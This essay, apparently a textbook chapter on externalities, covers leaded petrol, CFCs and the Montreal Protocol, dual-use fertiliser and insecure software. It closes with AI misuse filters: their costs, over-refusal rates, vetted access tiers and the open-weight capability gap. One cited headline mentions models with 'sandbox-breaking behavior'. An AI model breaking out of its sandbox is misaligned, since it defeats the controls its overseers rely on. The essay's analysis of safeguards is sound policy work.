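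However, these drivers knew less than the ones in the example. Some suspected that the new fuel would not perform as well. Few can have known that lead corroded spark plugs and exhaust systems, or that lead-free petrol saved 4 to 5 cents a gallon in maintenance (Gray and Azhari, 1972, *Saving Maintenance Dollars with Lead-Free Gasoline*). On those figures, switching would have paid even for a driver who cared about nobody's health. But drivers saw the higher price every time they filled up, and saw a rusty exhaust pipe only every few years. The poor sales therefore reflect ignorance as well as a low b.

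### The burden of proof in 1925

Refiners added lead to stop engine knock, in which fuel ignites too early and wastes power. Midgley discovered in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead prevented it. Alcohol did too, and Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* how Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting that October on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised the results. But he estimated that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. GM, Standard Oil and the chemical company DuPont instead set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the lead additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising. Once the companies had invested, Midgley and his boss denied that any alternative existed.

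The US Surgeon General asked in 1922 whether the companies had considered the danger to the public. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead in the air to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments.

In October 1924 a worker at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, ran around the plant in terror and died in a mental hospital within days. Four colleagues died over the next five days, and another 35 showed severe symptoms. At least six more workers died at DuPont and GM plants. The makers suspended sales of leaded petrol in May 1925, and later that month the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington with industry, unions and doctors.

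Everyone there agreed that the factory deaths had to stop. The deaths were sudden and easy to trace to an employer, so the companies had strong reasons to prevent more of them. The participants disagreed about slow exposure in the street. Yandell Henderson, a professor at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

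Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the Ethyl Corporation, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual hazard. Until then, he said, nobody should give up such a useful product because of an opinion. Another doctor at the conference wanted no sales until someone had shown that the fuel was safe. The historian Alan Loeb later used the name "Kehoe rule" for Kehoe's position that critics must prove harm before a company has to act.

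Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains that the rule suited the industry because the company could keep selling lead until somebody proved it harmful, while the public bore any illness in the meantime. The industry also paid for nearly all the research over the next four decades, and it could always find some remaining doubt.

The rule leaves out the harm that may occur while waiting for proof. Suppose leaded petrol saves motorists $100 million a year compared with the alternative, and has a one-in-four chance of causing $1 billion of illness a year. Selling it while waiting for proof gains $100 million a year at an expected cost of $250 million. If the chance of harm is only one in twenty, the expected cost falls to $50 million and selling it makes sense. The opposite rule, which requires proof of safety before sale, would keep many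 useful products off the market because no experiment can rule out every danger. The amount of proof required should therefore depend on the size of the possible harm and on how good the substitutes are. The conference lasted less than seven hours and hardly discussed alcohol, a possible substitute for lead.

A committee of seven experts then spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use over a longer time might cause disease that its study could not detect. The committee wanted the research to continue. The US Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left further studies to the industry.

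Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926. Ten years later the Federal Trade Commission called Ethyl petrol "entirely safe" and ordered a competitor to stop criticising it. Drivers who wanted cleaner fuel could no longer learn about the danger from Ethyl's competitors, the companies with the best reason to publicise it.

### How Patterson and Needleman found the harm

Kehoe compared factory workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. They had lead in their bodies too, which seemed to confirm his view.

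The geochemist Clair Patterson became interested in lead pollution while measuring the age of the Earth, because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his rock samples. He learned to work in exceptionally clean conditions, then began to ask where the lead came from. In 1965 he estimated that the average American had about 100 times the natural concentration of lead in the blood. City air contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, 2,000 times his estimate of the natural level. The lead levels Kehoe called normal were typical only because everyone was exposed.

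A harm that reaches everyone is therefore especially hard to detect. Doll and Hill could find some non-smokers, but Kehoe had no unexposed people for comparison. Patterson had to look for evidence from before the pollution, in Greenland ice and ancient mummies.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Representatives of the Ethyl Corporation visited Patterson and, by his account, tried to buy his support with research money. He refused. His long-standing contract with the Public Health Service lapsed soon afterwards, and the American Petroleum Institute ended its contract with him.

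Patterson had shown that people carried unnatural amounts of lead, but he had not measured what it did to them. Herbert Needleman, a doctor, collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, because teeth preserve a record of lead exposure over several years. His 1979 study found that children with more lead in their teeth scored about five IQ points lower on average, although none of them had obvious symptoms.

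A loss of five IQ points, which the industry dismissed as small, could double the number of children who need special help at school, even though no parent would notice it in one child. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of children score below 70 and another 2.3% score above 130. If every child loses five points, the share below 70 rises to about 4.8% and the share above 130 falls to about 1%.

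Children with more lead in their teeth often came from poorer homes, which could also lower their scores. Needleman adjusted for such differences, but an observational study cannot completely rule out their effect. Teeth also cannot show whether the lead came from petrol or old paint. The best evidence on the source came from national blood tests. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average level in people's blood fell by 37%. Blood lead also rose every summer, when people drove more. It is hard to think of another source that would follow petrol sales across both years and seasons.

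### How the United States removed the lead

The need to protect catalytic converters, rather than concern about children's health, forced the first cuts in lead. Carmakers planned to fit converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, but lead ruins the platinum that converters use to clean exhaust gases. The EPA therefore required new cars with converters to run on unleaded petrol, starting with 1975 models. It also limited the average amount of lead that refineries could use. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports an estimate that the refinery limits accounted for about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from older cars leaving the road.

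In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the refinery limits, and almost everyone expected it to relax them. A year later the EPA tightened them instead. Loeb notes in *Leading the Charge* that many refiners who had long opposed regulating lead now opposed deregulation. Several large companies had already bought the equipment to make petrol with less lead. A company that has paid for a precaution loses sales to any rival that can leave it out, so it gains when the law makes the rival pay too.

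In 1985 the EPA ordered a 90% cut in the lead content of leaded petrol, from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 grams by the start of 1986. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the agency's own analysis, estimated the effects for 1986.

| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less medical care and remedial teaching for children | 600 |
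| Less illness and death from high blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Lower maintenance costs | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Extra cost of refining** | **608** |

The largest figure is the least certain, because it rests mainly on two new studies of blood pressure and on a value of $1 million for each death avoided. The EPA did not rely on it when it set the limit, and without it the benefits are still about three times the cost. The figure for children is probably too low. It includes $3,500 for each of the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below the official danger level in 1986, but nothing for the permanent loss of intelligence they would avoid.

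Savings on maintenance and fuel exceeded the extra cost of refining, so drivers as a group would have gained even if lead had been harmless. Part of the reason they had not switched was how filling stations set prices. Unleaded petrol cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to produce, but stations charged about 7 cents more for it. For a car driven 10,000 miles a year at 15 miles per gallon, the 7 cents added up to $47 a year, while the maintenance savings were about $17. A 2-cent difference would have added only $13. The higher price also led some drivers to put leaded petrol into cars that needed unleaded. An EPA survey in 1983 found that owners of about 15.5% of these cars had done so, which ruined the catalytic converters and increased emissions of other pollutants.

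### How refiners traded lead credits

Small, old refineries found it much harder than large ones to replace lead. From late 1982, the EPA let one refinery exceed the lead limit if another stayed below it by the same total amount. Suppose removing a gram of lead costs a modern refinery 1 cent and an old one 6 cents. The modern refinery removes 10 million grams more than it has to and sells the credits to the old one for 3 cents each. The old refinery saves $300,000, the modern one makes $200,000, and the country's cars emit the same amount of lead as they would without the trade. This kind of trading works when a gram does about the same harm whichever refinery adds it, which was roughly true of lead because refineries sold petrol far from where they made it.

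From 1985, refiners could also save credits for later. They used less lead than the rules allowed that year and banked about 10.6 billion grams, which they drew on in 1986 and 1987 as they adjusted to the much stricter limit. Credits cost less than 1 cent a gram before banking began and 2 to 5 cents afterwards. By mid-1987, refiners were trading more than half of all the lead they used. Newell and Rogers report that the system saved hundreds of millions of dollars, though this is an estimate because the EPA did not collect prices.

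The rule also created an unplanned business in diluting leaded petrol, which earned credits because the limit applied to lead per gallon. A filling station that mixed 9,000 gallons of petrol containing 1.1 grams per gallon with 1,000 gallons of alcohol had 9,900 grams of lead in 10,000 gallons. The limit allowed 11,000 grams, so the station could sell 1,100 credits without removing any lead. By early 1986, about 600 of these "alcohol blenders" were reporting trades, more than twice the number of ordinary refineries. Their reports contained so many mistakes that they overwhelmed the EPA's computer system, and some sellers of invalid credits may have disappeared before anyone caught them. A regulator copying the scheme should decide in advance who may earn credits.

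### The lead that remains

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, when hardly any remained on sale. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the Bayway deaths. Lead does not break down, so soil beside old roads still contains it.

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel and are now the largest source of lead in American air, according to AVweb's *Unleaded Avgas Airport Playbook Lands Before Final FAA Plan*. The EPA formally found in 2023 that these emissions endanger public health. Pilots bear a small part of the harm, and most of the rest falls on people who live or work near airports. But Congress requires airports that sold the fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless a safe replacement for nearly all piston aircraft arrives sooner. The rule exists because engine failure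 caused by the wrong fuel is also dangerous.

The US Federal Aviation Administration published a plan in July 2026 that aims to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, and two years later in Alaska. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* describes three competing replacements. None of their makers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, so a pilot using one replacement on a long trip might land at an airport that sells only another.

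### From safer refrigerators to the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs in 1928 as a non-flammable, non-toxic replacement. Owners bore the danger from a leaking refrigerator and could understand it, so they had good reason to pay for a safer one. In this respect, the market succeeded in supplying safety. Manufacturers soon used CFCs in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids as well.

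In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to the gases afterwards. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O₃), the gas that shields people from that same light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

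The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

The OECD notes that these gases do the same damage wherever someone releases them. The world had about 4 billion people in 1974. If a spray can did $1 of harm, the buyer's share was on average about one four-billionth of a dollar, so b was even closer to zero than for leaded petrol.

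American shoppers nevertheless bought far fewer spray cans after the news spread. The household-products company S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in its sprays in 1975, three years before a federal ban on most such uses took effect. The private-return formula cannot explain this because it leaves out conscience. Many people will give up something to avoid harming others, but usually not much. Switching from a spray deodorant to a roll-on took little sacrifice, since the roll-on worked about as well and often cost less. Far fewer drivers were willing to pay an extra cent or two a gallon for unleaded petrol.

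The boycott also could not affect most other uses of CFCs. Someone buying a sofa or a computer could not see that a factory had used CFCs to make the foam or clean the circuit boards, and no refrigerators without CFCs were on sale. Most European countries and Japan kept using CFCs in sprays, and other uses grew quickly. By the mid-1980s, world production was close to its 1974 level again.

### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

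DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, responded to Molina and Rowland much as Kehoe had responded to Henderson. It promised to stop making the gases if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, and in the meantime opposed further limits. For a few years the evidence seemed to support waiting. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued use of CFCs to eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had cut its estimate to 2–4%. DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, because nobody would pay several times as much for them while CFCs remained legal.

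In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in earlier decades. None of the computer models had predicted this. Other scientists soon worked out that ice particles in the extremely cold Antarctic air were speeding up the reactions that destroy ozone.

DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support an international limit on CFCs. In March 1988, after a large scientific review had found ozone losses over populated countries too, it said it would stop making them. The evidence influenced the company because it had staked its reputation on following it. But DuPont also had commercial reasons. It feared that the United States alone would restrict CFCs, which would help its European competitors, and it expected to do well in the market for substitutes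 that a worldwide limit would create. CFCs provided only about 2% of its revenue. Like the refiners that had already removed lead, DuPont could gain from a rule that applied to every producer.

### Why the Montreal Protocol held

In September 1987, 24 governments and the European Community agreed in Montreal to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty, the Montreal Protocol, took effect in 1989, and the following year in London its members agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. Every UN member state has since joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

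In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that most environmental treaties change little. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or keep its promises, so a treaty works only if it gives each state its own reason to cooperate. Barrett finds several such reasons in the case of the Montreal Protocol.

First, some countries would have cut CFCs anyway because they had enough to gain. The EPA estimated that meeting the treaty's limits would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, and about $3.6 trillion if the others joined in. The benefit estimates cover many decades and depend heavily on the value placed on a life, but even a fiftieth of the lower one would exceed the cost.

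Substitutes kept that cost low. About two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and many could also make the replacements, so they lost much less from the treaty than a coal mine would from a ban on coal.

Trade measures gave the other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Suppose joining would cost a country $100 million and bring it only $30 million in benefits from its own cuts. It saves $70 million by staying out, as long as it can still trade. If it loses $1.5 million for every member that refuses to trade with it, it will stay out when there are 20 members, because it loses only $30 million, but join when there are 60, because it would lose $90 million. Each country that joins makes staying out more expensive for the rest. The tipping point is 47 members, and a payment of $40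 million towards the cost of joining would lower it to about 20.

India's decision fits this pattern. It had planned to make and use more CFCs, and at first it refused to join the treaty. By 1992 it was losing potential export markets and could get money for the change if it joined, so it signed, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Because the trade measures and the money worked together, India's case cannot show whether either would have been enough alone. The trade threat was credible because members gained by carrying it out. Without it, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, undoing the members' cuts.

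The treaty has not prevented all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell once this became public and the Chinese government acted. Scientists were able to detect the increase because a worldwide network of stations monitors the air. A treaty on something nobody can measure from outside would lack that protection.

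As Sunstein points out, greenhouse gases, like the gases that deplete ozone, stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and no country can solve either problem alone. But climate change meets Barrett's conditions much less well. Cutting greenhouse gases costs more than replacing CFCs did, and most of the benefit goes to other countries, so few governments gain by making deep cuts alone. Solar power and electric cars have become cheap, but nearly every industry still uses fossil fuels, whereas CFCs had few uses. Trade measures would have to cover a huge range of goods, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett instead suggests separate but linked agreements for individual gases. In 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel,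 cement and a few other products, a much milder measure than the ban on trading CFCs. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no penalty for countries that stay out, and India faced no consequences for announcing plans to double its coal production shortly before joining.

### Telling the two kinds of harm apart

To choose a remedy, a legislator should calculate the country's share of the harm, as was done for the buyer. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents $5 of harm. If 90% of that harm would fall inside the country, the country gets back $4.50 and should require the precaution whatever its neighbours do. If the harm would spread evenly across the world's population and the country has 4% of it, the country gets back only 20 cents, so it needs other countries to act too.

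| Question | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the pollutant stay in the air? | Mostly days or weeks | Fifty years or more |
| Where does the harm fall? | Mainly near the traffic | All over the world |
| What happened when the United States acted alone? | Lead in Americans' blood fell quickly | World production recovered after the ban on most spray cans |
| Did cheating by one country undo the others' work? | Hardly | Yes |

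The last two rows are the most useful in practice, because they can be checked against what happened when one country or state moved first. Some cases mix local and wider harm. Some American lead reached the ice of Greenland, and a coal power station produces both soot that harms its neighbours and carbon dioxide that warms the whole planet. In such cases, the local harm alone may justify a national rule, and other countries then benefit at no cost to themselves. A country may also have reason to act alone if the worldwide harm is large enough. If the precaution prevented $50 of worldwide harm for the same $1, the country with 4% of the people would get back $2 and should act alone, much as the EPA's figures suggested for CFCs.

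When most of the harm falls within one country, its legislature can require the precaution, tax the product or let companies trade permits, as long as it applies the same rule to imports. A worldwide harm requires an agreement that leaves each government better off joining than staying out, with a way to detect cheating. Waiting for such an agreement on leaded petrol would have been a mistake, because each country that stopped using it protected its own children within a few years.

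## Checking whether the harm is done by the product's users: fertiliser, software and AI misuse

A dual-use product has useful properties that also let some of its users harm others. Nearly every bag of fertiliser, for example, ends up on a field, but a very few have ended up in bombs. The harm falls on outsiders, as it did with leaded petrol. But while every car that burned leaded petrol added a little lead to the air, only a tiny fraction of a dual-use product's buyers cause harm, and they do so on purpose. A safeguard has to restrain every buyer to stop those few, and it inconveniences the honest majority while bringing them little benefit.

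### Why honest buyers prefer the unsafe version

A smoke filter that makes a stove harder to light costs the company its parts and also the money that annoyed buyers will no longer pay. For dual-use products, this second cost is often the larger one. If c is the cost of the safeguard and u is the usefulness that honest buyers lose, measured by what they would pay to get it back, a profit-seeking company adopts the safeguard only if

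H × [b·q·(1−λ) + λ·δ] ≥ c + u

For leaded petrol, b was tiny, and it is zero for an honest buyer of a dual-use product, because someone who never attacks anyone prevents no attacks by buying a restricted copy. If courts also blame only the attacker, λ is zero, and so is the entire left side. The company then loses money even on a safeguard that costs nothing to install, because buyers would pay more for a copy without it.

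Suppose an AI service has a million customers, ten of whom use it to do a total of $30 million of damage a year. A filter would prevent $20 million of that. It would add $2 per customer in computing costs, and by blocking some harmless requests it would make the service worth $6 less to the average honest customer.

| Per customer, per year | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an honest customer | $300 | $294 |
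| Cost of running the service | $100 | $102 |
| Value minus cost | $200 | $192 |
| Harm to outsiders | $30 | $10 |
| Value to everyone, after harm | $170 | $182 |

If competition pushes prices down to cost, each of the 999,990 honest customers is $8 better off with the unfiltered service, so they all choose it, as do the ten attackers. Society is $12 per customer worse off. Better information would not change what anyone buys, though it might change how they vote. The filter would pay for itself if the company expected to pay promptly for at least 40% of the harm it prevents.

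The average loss of $6 may be spread very unevenly. Perhaps 1% of customers are security researchers who lose $500 each, while everyone else loses about $1. If the company can check a researcher's identity and purpose for $100, it can give the researchers an unfiltered version. Averaged over all customers, the checks cost $1 and save $5, so the total cost of the safeguard drops from $8 to $4. This works only if few attackers pass the check.

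### Fertiliser after the bombings

Ammonium nitrate supplies crops with nitrogen, but it can also explode. In 1995 a bomb made with it killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Victims sued ICI Explosives, which they said had made the material, and in 1998 a federal appeals court rejected their claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*. The court held that the bombers' crime, not the company's conduct, was the legal cause of the deaths. It also rejected the argument that the product was defective, which under Oklahoma law meant more dangerous than its ordinary buyer would expect, because the ordinary buyer of fertiliser is a farmer and the product was as safe as a farmer would expect.

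In 1993 a bomb killed six people at the World Trade Center. The site's owner sued several fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have sold a less explosive product. Another appeals court dismissed the case in 1999, reasoning that the fertiliser was not dangerous as sold and that the terrorists had turned it into something else.

There is a good argument for these rulings, since a maker that had to pay for bombings would pass the cost on to farmers, who had done nothing wrong. But the rulings also set λ at about zero for a company deciding whether to develop a safer fertiliser, and farmers had little reason to pay extra for one. In 2008 Honeywell announced a blend that was much harder to detonate. It contained 26% nitrogen, compared with about 34% in ordinary ammonium nitrate, so a farmer would have to haul and spread nearly a third more of it for the same amount of nitrogen, though it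 also supplied sulphur, which is useful on soils that lack it. In 2013 Sandia National Laboratories announced another formula, developed with US government money because no customer would have paid for the research, and gave up its patent rights so that anyone could use it.

Governments mostly tried to control who could buy the fertiliser. In 2007 Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers. The department proposed rules in 2011, at an estimated cost of between $300 million and about $1 billion over ten years, but had not completed them a decade later. If each death is valued at $10 million, as in the air-crash example, the Oklahoma City deaths alone are a loss of $1.68 billion. Even at the highest cost estimate, the rules would be worth their cost if they prevented one such bombing about every 17 years. Nobody can say whether they would, because these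 attacks are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. The European Union went further and, from 2021, barred members of the public, but not farmers, from buying the stronger grades.

Efforts to keep fertiliser from bombers have had mixed results. In 2004 staff at a London storage depot became suspicious of a customer storing 600 kilograms of ammonium nitrate and called the police, who secretly swapped it for something harmless. Five men later received life sentences. Such vigilance places almost no burden on farmers. But the man who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011 had bought his fertiliser legally. Sales controls also protect outsiders only if buyers cannot easily turn to a seller who does not apply them. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but smugglers kept bringing in a related product from Pakistan, where it remained legal.

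### Software that attacks strangers

In 2001 the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as many security failures as bad engineering. Software costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, and people want the program that everyone else uses. The first company to win a large share of the market can therefore keep it for years. If winning a market is worth $1 billion, and six more months of security testing would cut a company's chance of winning from 40% to 20%, the delay would cost the company $200 million in expected profit, far more than the testing itself. Anderson considered it rational to ship early and fix the problems by the third version.

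Anderson noticed another reason sellers leave security out. A new operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. A seller still trying to attract those companies will omit security, and may add it later when customers can no longer easily switch.

This reasoning applies whether a flaw hurts the software's own users or strangers, but users object more to flaws that hurt them. In 2002, after a series of worms (programs that spread by themselves) damaged its customers' systems, Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months to look for security flaws. It had already won its market by then, as Anderson's account would predict.

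When an attacker hijacks a computer to attack someone else, its owner may not notice. Anderson cited a remark by the economist Hal Varian that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers from viruses but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers from attacking a big company's website. In *The Economics of Information Security*, published in *Science* in 2006, Anderson and Tyler Moore later pointed out that attackers were increasingly using infected machines against other people and leaving the owners' files alone, which gave the owners even less reason to pay for protection.

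The Mirai attacks of 2016 followed this pattern. Mirai was a program that took over poorly secured cameras, home routers and video recorders and used them to flood websites with traffic. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. In September it knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline. Its creators then published the code, and in October an attack on the internet company Dyn made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of a day.

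Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later estimated that the attack on Krebs cost the owners of 24,000 hijacked devices about $324,000 in electricity and internet traffic, or $13.50 per device. Owners with a flat-rate internet plan would have paid almost none of that. Their cameras still worked, so they had no reason to complain to the shop, and the manufacturers lost few sales. A better password system, which Britain has required by law since 2024, would have protected most of the devices.

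Unlike the bombers, the camera owners did not choose to harm anyone. For them, b is low because they hardly suffer, and q is low because they do not know what is happening. A law that made owners liable would apply to people who could not have judged the risk, so the manufacturer is better placed to prevent the harm.

### What a misuse filter costs

AI misuse resembles the fertiliser case in that a few customers may deliberately use a model to cause harm, and the software case in that the company that ships first may win the market. The usual safeguard is a filter, a second program that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Developers have published some figures for its cost.

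In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a filter called *Constitutional Classifiers*, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later Anthropic described a successor that added about 1% to the computing cost and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. If running a model for one customer costs $100 a year, the cost of the safeguard, c, fell from about $24 to $1. Engineers reduced c much faster than any law could have raised the cost of an attack to the developer.

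Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology. A security engineer looking for a flaw to fix asks many of the same questions as a thief, whereas few people outside a laboratory ask for help with dangerous biology. When Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters cautiously. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrong refusal and cannot be compared directly with the one in 2,000.

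The loss falls heavily on security firms. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security company Hacktron write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that they began testing downloadable models partly because restrictions on the leading models interfered with their defensive work. They object less to outright refusals than to hidden restrictions, which make a model perform worse without explanation. Hacktron sells its own security tools and is only one buyer, but it is the sort the formula predicts, an honest, well-informed buyer looking for a version without the safeguard.

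### One model sold in two versions

Anthropic tries to reduce this loss by giving vetted customers fewer restrictions. On November 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters and costs the same.

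Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists what Fable blocks, including most biology research and high-risk security work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems. An older, less capable Claude model answers the blocked request instead, so the customer loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which makes u smaller.

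In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust. If so, the company reduced the inconvenience to honest users without weakening protection, though it made the comparison itself. Large business customers can also use Mythos without going through the vetting programme for security work, if they use it inside a product that scans their code for flaws. The product limits what they can do with the model, so Anthropic has less need to know who they are.

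Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for patterns of misuse across many requests. A bank or law firm might object to that more than to an occasional refusal. Anthropic is testing a version of this monitoring that runs on the customer's own systems.

### Holding a model back

Anthropic has also given up some sales entirely. At the end of November 2026 it postponed the general release of some of its frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A filter slightly reduces the value of every sale, but a delay stops all of a model's general sales while it lasts, and a model may lead the market for only a few months.

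On the formula alone, a company with b and λ near zero would not do this. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei accepts that competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that good practices attract employees, which pushes rivals to copy them. In that account, staff give companies a reason to provide some safety by choosing where to work, much as informed asbestos workers might have done. The formula leaves out this effect, as well as the founders' beliefs, the wish to stay on good terms with governments, and the chance that courts will one day make developers pay for misuse.

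*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, is sceptical because outsiders cannot check most of the company's decisions to wait. But it also reports evidence that waiting hurts the company's business. Amodei had written in October that holding back an earlier Mythos model from February to June probably lost the company much of a several-month lead, and the company warned investors in its stock-market listing filing that safety measures could reduce revenue. The shares rose by about 7% on the day the delays made headlines, but this is very weak evidence of how investors judged the delays, since index funds had to buy the stock that day.

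### How long one company's safeguards protect outsiders

A developer can filter a model only while people have to use it through the developer's own service. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot monitor or recall the copies. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a filtered one, an attacker no longer needs the filtered one, just as a bomb-maker in Afghanistan did not need to buy fertiliser from a local shop.

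*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models as the time since the best closed model reached the score of today's best open one. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a general index of ability, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For misuse, the gap in a particular dangerous skill matters more. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

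One case fits these estimates. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had similar abilities and no meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in this field.

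Suppose a filter blocks an ability that attackers would use to do $50 million of damage a month, and costs honest users $10 million a month. If an equal open-weight model appears six months later, the filter will have prevented up to $300 million of damage at a cost of $60 million. Keeping it for another year would cost honest users a further $120 million, while attackers used the open-weight model instead. The sensible policy is to keep the filter on the newest abilities and relax it on older ones. Letting an older model answer blocked requests does roughly this. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a programming test on which, by September, an open-weight model scored within about four points of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that now answers Fable's blocked security questions.

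The gap probably understates the protection somewhat. The largest open-weight models need about 1.5 terabytes of memory and a cluster of expensive chips, and the best one that fits on a single server is noticeably weaker. These hardware requirements would stop a teenager more easily than an organised gang, which could rent the hardware. Raschka also compares only models that the public can use, so a laboratory may have had a model with the same ability for months before the measured gap begins.

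Developers can lengthen the gap a little by preventing distillation, in which competitors train new models on the answers of existing ones. Anthropic says its latest defences cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. The company's interest largely matches the public's here, because each copy takes customers and lacks the filter, so regulators don't have to push companies to prevent copying.

### The same models in defenders' hands

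A six-month delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use. The defenders who received Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer who uses the Claude models to secure the Firefox browser, as saying that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

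Filters that slow down defenders therefore do some harm to outsiders too. If a filter prevents $20 million of attacks but also prevents repairs that would have stopped $15 million of other attacks, H is only $5 million, and the filter in the example above would no longer be worth its cost of $8 million. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argues for wide access in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), saying that giving a tool to only 200 organisations hardly helps the industry as a whole. Vetting works best for big companies with security departments, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may never apply.

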